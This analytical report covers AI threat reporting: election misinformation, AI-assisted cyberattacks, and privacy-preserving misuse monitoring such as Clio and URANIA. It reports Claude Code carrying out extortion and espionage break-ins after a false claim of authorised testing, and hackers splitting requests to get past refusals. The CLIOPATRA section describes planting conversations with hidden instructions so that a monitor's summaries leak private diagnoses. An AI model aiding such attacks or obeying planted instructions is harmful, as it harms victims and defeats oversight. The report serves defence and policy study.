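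Chatbots could also mislead voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit in which chatbots were right about 92–95% of the time on most questions about how to vote, but did worse in Spanish. Ahmed reported that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own. Experts also worry that voters will both fall for fakes and start to doubt what is real, according to Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, and counting fakes would not detect that doubt.

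Nobody has shown that AI-made content changed the outcome of a national election in 2024 or 2026, but some of it now reaches large audiences. Covert operators still mostly fail on social media, though they now get articles into real newspapers, and domestic campaigns can pay to show AI-made advertisements to millions of people. Newspapers and advertising platforms can see this activity better than AI companies can. For example, an editor could have stopped Dr Godsin by checking whether he existed, without knowing which model wrote his articles.

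## Cyberattacks, from the first reports in 2024 to autumn 2026

AI companies' threat reports also cover hackers, and the companies' view of this danger changed sharply between 2024 and 2026. Evidence from outside the companies is better for cyberattacks than for influence operations, because victims find intruders in their systems and report them to security agencies, regulators and specialist firms.

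### From limited help to automated attacks

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers working for several governments had used OpenAI's models to look up information, translate texts and fix code. The two companies judged that this gave the hackers only limited, incremental help. In January 2025, Google similarly concluded that hackers using its Gemini models were getting routine work done faster but had not gained new capabilities.

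In August 2025, Anthropic reported a case that did not fit this pattern. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal organisations' data and demand money for not publishing it. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for weak points, helped to break in, sorted the stolen files and studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, typically between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic predicted that such operations would become more common.

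Two months later, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its own models had given hackers new tactics or abilities. It had banned Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-speaking groups that were developing malware or writing deceptive emails. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian speakers asked for pieces of code that looked harmless on their own, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

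OpenAI and Anthropic had recorded different stages of hackers' work. Hackers used Claude Code in live break-ins, so Anthropic's logs contained much of the attack. OpenAI's logs contained the preparations, and it could not verify what the hackers later did with the code. Each company could therefore be right about its own cases, but anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have been far less worried.

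In November 2025, Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign by a group it suspected of working for a state. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and built software around it to link the stages of an attack. Claude ran the commands itself and made decisions as it went, including what data to collect. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

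By September 2026, Anthropic had found this way of working in every class of hacker it investigated, from state espionage groups to lone individuals. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which function much like temporary passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A suspected Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlighted an operation run partly by Chinese undergraduates, which found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

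Anthropic again chose its most notable cases, which show that very different people could run such attacks but not how many did. Publication was also slow, since the oldest activity dated from December 2025, nine months before the report.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, tried to measure a trend by analysing 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of accounts banned for hacking in that year, because they had enough detail about them to identify the users' methods.

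They summarised what each user had done, listed the techniques involved, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue sorts techniques into 14 tactics, or goals, from researching a target to damaging it. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three components: how threatening the user appeared ($T$), how much the model contributed to the harm requested ($M$), and the actual or potential impact ($I$). Security analysts traditionally multiply the components of risk, one of which is the target's vulnerability ($V$). Guru and colleagues added theirs:

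$$\text{traditional risk}=T\times V\times I,\qquad \text{risk score}=T+M+I$$

Multiplying the components makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any one ingredient is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users and techniques deserved defenders' attention, and a score of zero can hide some of them. They give the example of an inexperienced user who, while playing with a coding agent, accidentally makes a working program that can break into computers and spread by itself. If each component were worth up to 33 points, this user might score 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 27 for potential impact, which add up to 57 but multiply to zero. Multiplication would also give zero to a criminal who had built working malware but had no known victim.

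Adding the scores has drawbacks too. A user with dangerous plans and no victims can score as high as one who stole from a hospital with little skill, so a rise in scores does not mean that more attacks succeeded. The total may also depend on how much investigators find out. If they score impact low when they see no damage, finding a victim later will raise the total even though the user has done nothing new.

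In the study, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods, the gap of 22.6 percentage points would be more than six times its standard error.

Selection is a much better one. Suppose that a share $p$ of all malicious users are medium risk or higher, and that such a user is $k$ times as likely as a low-risk user to end up in the study. The share $s$ that the study finds is then given by

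$$\frac{s}{1-s}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left-hand side grew about 2.5 times, from 0.50 to 1.28. If $k$ grew by the same factor, that would explain the whole increase, even if nothing about the hackers changed. That would be a big change in detection, but Anthropic did change its detection during the study. After the extortion case of August 2025, it began developing a classifier for that type of activity and another new detection method. Tools built to find live break-ins will bring more of them into the sample.

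Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier users, but they also point to a change in what users asked for. Requests to find the accounts on a network, which usually come from someone already inside it, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%. These changes are in the expected direction, but they are small compared with the rise in riskier users, and a new detection tool could also have produced them. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16 throughout, which is some evidence that investigators were not simply recording more about each account.

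The study also concludes that more hackers are using AI. A rising share of riskier accounts can't establish that, because the share would also rise if low-risk hackers switched to another company's model.

### Why counting techniques did not work

Before AI, an attacker who used many techniques was probably experienced or well funded, so the number of techniques was a reasonable way to judge the threat. The number of techniques a banned account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The correlation for technical skill was barely higher, at 0.28, after the researchers removed the part of the score that measured skill. The group behind the November 2025 campaign had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk ones.

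A beginner can now ask a chatbot about 30 techniques in an afternoon. Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing attacks, including 560 who were developing malware. Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The espionage group stood out mainly because it had Claude carry out a whole sequence of steps with little human help. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for that, so an analyst counting the catalogue's categories would have missed it.

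The link between live break-ins and high scores is partly circular. The score measures how much the model contributed to harm and what damage could follow, and someone already inside a network will rate high on both. To show that the score predicts harm, Anthropic would have to compare it with an independent measure, such as victims' losses. The finding about technique counts is less open to this objection, because it mostly shows that counting techniques, a familiar shortcut, no longer works.

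### The rise in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which keeps one of the longer official counts, dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 a year earlier, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. This count had more than doubled before Anthropic reported the automated espionage campaign. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the weekly rate had held fairly steady since October 2025.

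In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that three months later nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security patches software makers were issuing. The position was similar on 3 November, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

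Three weeks later, on 24 November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no figure. This and the earlier statement could both be true, because victims take time to discover and report a break-in, and because AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks if hackers are only changing their tools.

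American agencies saw something similar. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available program that lets a language model run many stages of an attack. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, dates its malicious use to August. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Because of an executive order, the FBI writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

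Part of the apparent rise may come from defenders getting better at recognising AI's involvement. The FBI described signs of an AI agent at work, such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, and defenders who know these signs will identify more AI attacks. The total number of breaches is a better measure in this respect, because counting breaches doesn't require recognising whether AI was involved.

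A Reuters survey of 16 security firms suggests that the total did increase. It found increases in breaches of 30% to 100%, according to Kobie (2026), *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*. Kobie's opening line that breaches have doubled fits only the top of that range. Security firms profit from alarm, but they have less reason to invent work they then turn down. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach.

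Counts of breaches can overstate the number of attacks. In one case Anthropic reported, a single break-in at a software company exposed data from about 200 of its customers, each of which might have reported a breach.

Outages are a worse measure. In mid-November, failures hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks, just as the FBI published its alert about ARTEX. Stanton found no evidence connecting them. Defenders may have caused some of the outages themselves, since CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) notes that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have caused some disruption.

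### A lead time of about ten months

Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign in November 2025, about ten months before the rise, which the NCSC dates to September 2026. The public did not learn of the rise until late November 2026, a year after Anthropic's account. The lead time is different when measured from other signals.

| Anthropic's finding | Published | Months before September 2026 |
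|---|---|---|
| One criminal uses an agent against at least 17 organisations | August 2025 | 13 |
| Largely automated espionage campaign | November 2025 | 10 |
| Riskier users make up a growing share of banned accounts | June 2026 | 3 |
| Same way of working in every class of hacker investigated | September 2026 | 0 |

Individual cases gave earlier warning than the statistics did. One case was enough to show that a single person could attack 17 organisations with an agent, while Anthropic needed a year of data on banned accounts to look for a trend. But the cases could not show when the method would spread, and anyone following the subject in November 2025 would also have read OpenAI's more reassuring report from October.

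OpenAI's judgement did not turn out to be false. In November 2026, with attacks rising, the NCSC still found that hackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported. What had changed was the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. A criminal has a reason to attack when

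$$q\,v>c$$

where $q$ is the chance of success, $v$ is the expected gain from a success and $c$ is the cost of trying. If one attempt in a hundred brings in $5,000, an attempt is worth $50 on average. It makes no sense for a hacker whose time would cost $200, but it does for one who can send an agent for $5. These figures are invented, but they show how attacks can multiply without anyone inventing a new one. The companies' early reports concentrated on new capabilities, when the cost of using old ones mattered more.

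Forecasters without access to the companies' logs also did fairly well. In May 2025, three months before Anthropic described the extortion case, the NCSC published an assessment looking ahead to 2027. It said the spread of AI tools was highly likely to enable a wider range of attackers to break into systems. Anthropic's reports added evidence that this was already happening and details of how.

It is harder to tell whether that detail helped defenders. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw, which suggests that organisations already had the right advice and many ignored it. But known methods leave less time to follow that advice when they run at machine speed, and the FBI now recommends that organisations automatically disable stolen passwords and disconnect infected systems, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Anthropic's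 November 2025 report was specific enough to justify that change. Software makers also patched far more flaws than usual in 2026, which may have prevented some attacks, though this was probably prompted more by AI's growing ability to find flaws than by the threat reports.

### Attacks that company logs miss

The NCSC attributes the low cost of the new attacks to hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software send requests to a company's model, and the resellers sell access to it without permission. Open models and resellers both make a company's own records a poor guide to the number of attacks.

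Hackers who run open models on their own computers don't appear in those records. According to CyberScoop, Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a hacker conference in November 2026 that many attackers use older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one case, a hacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave an AI agent rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike learned about such methods by tracking dozens of hacking groups, and an AI company that monitored only its own customers could not have learned about them.

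When people use stolen or resold access, the AI company still logs their requests, but often under the wrong name. During the ShinyHunters break-ins, a hacker stole a company's API key, which identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the AI company, the requests would at first have seemed to come from the customer whose key was stolen.

Some Chinese AI labs also made it harder to tell which model a hacker had used. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's finding that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. A hacker who thought he was using a DeepSeek model might therefore have been using Claude. Investigators who found his software would conclude that he had used DeepSeek, while Anthropic would see an account that belonged to neither the hacker nor an ordinary customer.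 This applies only to DeepSeek's online service, because a downloaded copy of a model does not forward requests.

Because of these gaps, a company may find fewer attacks even as the total rises. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks in one period use its models, so it could find at most 40. If attacks double to 200 but only 15% use its models, it could find at most 30. Bans make this more likely, since they give hackers a reason to move to an open model. Bans may also raise the share of high-risk accounts without any hacker becoming more dangerous, if those with simple needs leave and those who need a stronger model stay.

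Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to help with it. Those safeguards gave little protection against the autumn attacks, because older and weaker models were good enough for them.

### Usage data and capability tests

Capability tests avoid some of these problems. A tester gives a model a hacking task on a closed network and records whether the model succeeds. This shows what the model can do before any criminal has tried it. Anyone can also test an open model, even though nobody can monitor how people use it.

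Britain's AI Security Institute runs such tests on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network, five months before the NCSC's rise. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the testers had planted no flaw for the models to find, and that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their risk and put less of their equipment on the internet.

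The December result is a warning about attacks still to come. It came too late to warn of the autumn rise, and it concerned much stronger models than most of the attackers seem to have used. It also overstates what an ordinary customer could do, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can find a capable model without effective safeguards.

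Tests can also underestimate a model. The software around the model made a large difference in both the espionage campaign and the attacks that CrowdStrike tracked, so a tester who gives a model poor tools may conclude that it is harmless. Hackers have a strong incentive to find better tools, and a company can learn about those tools from its logs. Usage data also show which methods work on real systems, with their forgotten accounts and unpatched software. A few tests showed this by accident. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those accidents resembled the autumn attacks more closely than a search for new exploits would have.

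Usage data gave the earlier warning in this case, but tests could have made it more precise. After Anthropic described the espionage campaign in November 2025, a government institute could have rebuilt the method on a closed network and tried it with the best open models. It could have repeated the test whenever a new one appeared, and kept the details private. Once a cheap open model succeeded, the institute would have known roughly when AI companies could no longer contain the method by banning accounts.

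## Monitoring that protects privacy

A company has to look at what particular people typed to ban a hacker, follow a heavy user over several months or check a sample of flagged conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, so companies have good reason to study groups of users without exposing individuals. Anthropic and Google have built systems that do this. These systems can describe what very large numbers of people do with AI, but their privacy protections also make a small group of abusers hard to see.

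### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio has Claude models read conversations so that employees don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), who built it, explain in *Clio* how it processes a sample of conversations:

1. A small model reads each conversation and records its "facets", such as the language, the number of turns and what the user wanted. It describes the request in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
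2. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set number of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from a cluster, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short summary that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
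5. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The minimum is called an aggregation threshold. A model also rates how identifiable each summary is, and Clio removes those that could point to a person or a small group.
6. The larger model groups the remaining clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to people writing a dark comedy.

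The analyst sees summaries and counts but not the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so it is cheap enough to run often.

To test Clio's accuracy, researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such topics explains part of the drop. Real conversations are messier than artificial ones, but people who checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations judged 96% to be accurate.

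To test privacy, the researchers used a model to rate 5,000 real conversations at several stages of Clio's processing. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual descriptions, and none of the cluster summaries. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, its ratings were right 98% of the time. These are good results for accidental leaks, but they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because nobody in the sample was trying to make Clio reveal anything.

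### Abuse that filters missed

Clio can reveal patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. In one cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. They also banned a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues note that simple text matching would have missed several of these operations because the wording varied.

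Researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's filters. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where its ratings and the filters disagreed. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job applications, probably because the applications contain personal details. Since one program was judging another, the disagreements show where to look for errors but don't prove which program was right.

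However, Anthropic found the abusive networks using a version of Clio with fewer privacy protections. For safety work, it switches off the aggregation thresholds and the check for summaries that could identify someone, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. They need this access because Anthropic has to identify an account to ban it. The privacy tests therefore apply to Anthropic's research on usage but not to its search for misuse, where users' privacy depends on the company's rules about who may look at their data.

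### Differential privacy

Clio's research version has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Its protection depends on models recognising what is private, and Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* points out that such protection may not hold as the models change. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can affect what is published, and this guarantee does not depend on a model's judgement.

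Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as your conversation. A randomised procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every possible set of results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. When $\delta=0$, including your conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely if $\varepsilon=0.1$, or about 2.7 times as likely if $\varepsilon=1$. This limit holds regardless of what an attacker already knows about you.

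The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise $z$ has the density

$$f(z)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$$

One extra person shifts this curve by one unit, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires.

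*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a pipeline like Clio's. The system, built at Google, adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it measures the size of each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system counts the keywords in each cluster, again adding noise. A final model writes the cluster's summary from the top keywords alone, so it has no private details from the conversations to repeat.

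Protecting privacy makes the summaries less detailed. With the weakest protection tested, URANIA's summaries covered 72% of the topics that a version without privacy protection found. With the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The privacy parameters of all the steps add up to a total $\varepsilon$ of about 17 with the weakest protection and 5 with the strongest, so even the strongest is loose compared with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. The fixed keyword list also limits early warning, because a new kind of misuse may not have a keyword yet.

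URANIA also protects individual conversations rather than whole users, so someone who contributes 20 conversations could have an effective $\varepsilon$ 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues describe user-level protection as an open problem.

In October 2025, Google announced a system that protects both the published results and the data a model reads to produce them. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how it works in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some transcripts and specifies which programs may process them. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read, holds the keys. There, a model sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a business meeting or a note to self, and only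 totals with random noise added leave the environment. The published example used $\varepsilon=1$.

Outsiders can inspect the code and check that it is the code Google runs, which is a real improvement on trusting a company's promise. However, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a computation takes. They also explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee that Lagzdin and Ramage call "user-level" protects a user fully only if the phone's upload schedule is set up for that.

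Google's system is also much less useful for enforcement than Clio. Google could use it to learn that many people were transcribing scam calls, if someone had asked about scams, but not to identify which users to ban.

### Attacks on private summaries

The simplest leak happens when a summary quotes a user. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then had a program summarize each cluster of conversations by quoting examples from it. The planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped the leaks but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

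The perfect score overstates how well these defences work, because the deletion rules included the patterns of the planted strings. A rule that matches email addresses will not catch a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup". Clio doesn't quote users, so Mehta's result is mainly a warning to companies that build cruder versions.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more serious attack, on Clio itself, using a local copy they had built. They mixed the conversations of 100 invented patients with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset, then tried to discover the patients' illnesses. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases.

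The attack exploits the aggregation threshold that is meant to protect users. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the patient's. Clio then publishes the cluster only if the patient's conversation joins it and brings the total to 50. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the patient's disease in its summary.

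The table shows how often the attacker was confident enough to name a disease, and how often the answer was right. The last column comes from a separate test against URANIA, with a very weak setting of $\varepsilon=25$.

| Models running the system | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Correct answers, Clio | Correct answers, URANIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 51% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 35% |
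| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 48% |

The study's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which Anthropic does not use for Clio, so the result for Claude is more relevant. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version succeeded for 26% of patients if their conversations were mixed with 1,000 others, but only 2% if they were mixed with 100,000. Even the lower rate matters, because the attacker could be sure of those answers and a privacy system is supposed to protect everyone.

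Clio's last line of defence, a model that checks summaries for identifying details, flagged none of the 163 published summaries that gave away a patient's disease across the four families of models. It gave more than half of them a perfect score, with the explanation that they contained no names and that age, gender and symptoms were common information. Although each detail was common, the combination could identify someone.

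URANIA did better because its noise sometimes puts the wrong disease in a summary, so the attacker can't trust the answer. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon=25$ is almost meaningless, since $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion, but the noise still helped. Kairouz works at Google and co-authored both Google systems, so he has a stake in the comparison.

Anthropic considers the attack impractical. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) argues that outsiders don't know when a study will sample conversations or what questions it will cover, and that the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that abusers already send AI companies enormous numbers of conversations.

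Sampling seems the strongest of these defences, because the attacker cannot control whether the victim is in the sample. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each has a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so an attack on a chosen person would nearly always fail. The attacker would also have to plant about 20,000 copies to expect 49 in the sample. A company that analysed every conversation, as it might do to catch rare misuse, would lose this protection.

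Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack a real set of summaries. In two weeks they could not identify any user, though they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. They worked only from published summaries, so their audit does not rule out an attack that uses planted conversations. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes "substantially". This will make its published data safer, but new kinds of misuse will take longer to appear in it.

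### How thresholds and noise hide small groups

Suppose that 10 people start misusing a chatbot in a new way and that their number doubles every month. If a company publishes only clusters of at least 1,000 users, the pattern stays hidden until

$$10\times 2^{t}=1{,}000,\qquad t=\log_2 100\approx 6.6\text{ months}$$

A threshold of 100 would reveal it after 3.3 months, so lowering the threshold tenfold gives a little over three months' more warning. Sampling delays detection. If the company analyses one user in ten, the misuse has to reach about 10,000 people before 1,000 appear in the sample, which takes ten months.

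Serious misuse may never reach such numbers. Even if Clio had put all 832 accounts from Anthropic's study of banned hackers in one cluster, a threshold of 1,000 would have hidden it. OpenAI uses a lower threshold in its research on how people use ChatGPT, publishing results for groups of at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. But that rule would still hide a ring of ten accounts.

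Noise hides small groups in a different way. For a count protected by Laplace noise, with each user counted once, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt2}{\varepsilon}=\frac{1.414}{0.1}\approx 14$$

when $\varepsilon=0.1$. A ring of 10 accounts disappears in this, because the published figure could easily be 10 when the true number is zero, or negative when it is 10.

Growing misuse would be distinguishable from the noise before it passed the threshold. The pattern that doubles each month reaches 42 users, three standard deviations of the noise above zero, after about two months. But someone has to know which kind of misuse to count, because a company that watched 1,000 kinds at once would expect about seven false alarms of this size every month from the noise alone. Frequent publication also weakens the privacy protection unless the company adds more noise. To publish a count every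 week for a year with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, a company would have to give each week about 0.019, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to 74.

A weaker privacy setting can reveal the ring. With $\varepsilon=1$, the standard deviation of the noise is only 1.4, so ten accounts stand out clearly. Each member still has some protection, but the group has very little. This helps an investigator find a criminal ring, but the same setting would also expose a support group for abused women, which nobody should want.

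Companies can detect small-scale misuse while protecting privacy by applying different rules to internal monitoring and published data. Authorised staff can find a ring of ten users, while the public sees only data on large groups. Companies can still warn the public promptly, because they can describe a method of misuse without identifying anyone or giving a count, as threat reports do.

### Other ways to study conversations

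Outside researchers have several alternatives to a company's own summaries, one of which is to ask users to donate their chat histories. Researchers can then read whole conversations over long periods and ask donors what happened next. This works well for studying dependence or delusions but poorly for studying crime, since a scammer has no reason to volunteer. Donated chats may also contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

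Public datasets are easier to use because anyone can read them and check a finding. The best known is WildChat, a million conversations that researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Its users were unusual. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, many conversations were requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. In another public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a larger share of people than in WildChat were testing the limits of what the models would say. Neither dataset should be used to forecast ordinary use, though people who test limits may be worth watching for early signs of misuse.

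Vetted researchers can also work with a company's data under supervision. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, but the researchers received only cluster summaries and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations.

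The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but the company chose the partners and the data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards, but kept most clusters about misuse. The partnerships began in February and the first results appeared in August, so this arrangement is too slow to track a fast-moving harm unless the company can repeat studies quickly.

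The pilot also exposed problems with letting a model count harms. Researchers could not read Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat first, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic's instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That helps an investigator who doesn't want to miss anything, but someone using the clusters to measure a trend could mistake the effect of a badly worded question for a rise in misuse. Letting Claude answer "nothing notable" would prevent much of this.

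Each study in the pilot drew a separate random sample, which protects privacy but makes it impossible to see whether the same person grows more dependent over time. To track this, researchers could recruit a standing, representative panel, pay members to share their use of every chatbot they have, and survey them regularly about their health, work or studies. The panel could cover several companies at once, and even models on members' own computers if they agreed to install monitoring software.

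A panel is poorly suited to measuring rare harms. At the weekly rate of 0.07% that OpenAI estimated for possible psychosis or mania, 10,000 people would include about seven cases a week, too few to detect a doubling with confidence. People who know that researchers are watching are also unlikely to plan a fraud. A panel would therefore have been a good way to study homework or loneliness from 2023 onwards, but not cyberattacks.

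### The civil-liberties objection

One can object to monitoring even if nothing leaks, because reading everyone's conversations and rating how concerning they are is a form of surveillance, whether a person or a program does it. Mehta warns that people may stop asking chatbots about domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work if they fear that their questions will be analyzed, and these people may have nobody else to ask.

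The system is also easy to redirect. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations that related to American politics, voting or democratic participation, "even if only loosely", and ran Clio on them to look for abuse. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid but which is a normal part of democratic life. A government that gained control of the tool would only have to change one sentence in the instructions to find out which users were planning a protest.

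Tamkin and colleagues take this risk seriously, but reply that Clio stores summaries instead of full conversations, doesn't support analysis by location, and is open only to limited staff. They also argue that the underlying techniques were already widely available, and that publishing how Clio works helps set standards for others. A company that holds conversations can already search them, and having a model summarise millions of them exposes users less than having employees read even a small share. Victims of scams and break-ins also have a claim to protection, and without any monitoring Anthropic would not have found the spam network.

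This is a good defence of Clio as an alternative to human reading. It is less convincing on redirection, since a company can change its own access rules, and a court or government may force it to. Google's design protects against redirection better because the phone releases data only for processing steps published in advance, though this requires giving up the ability to trace anyone. A company that wants to keep that ability could at least log every query its staff run on the data and let an outside auditor inspect the log, which would make a search for protesters hard to hide.

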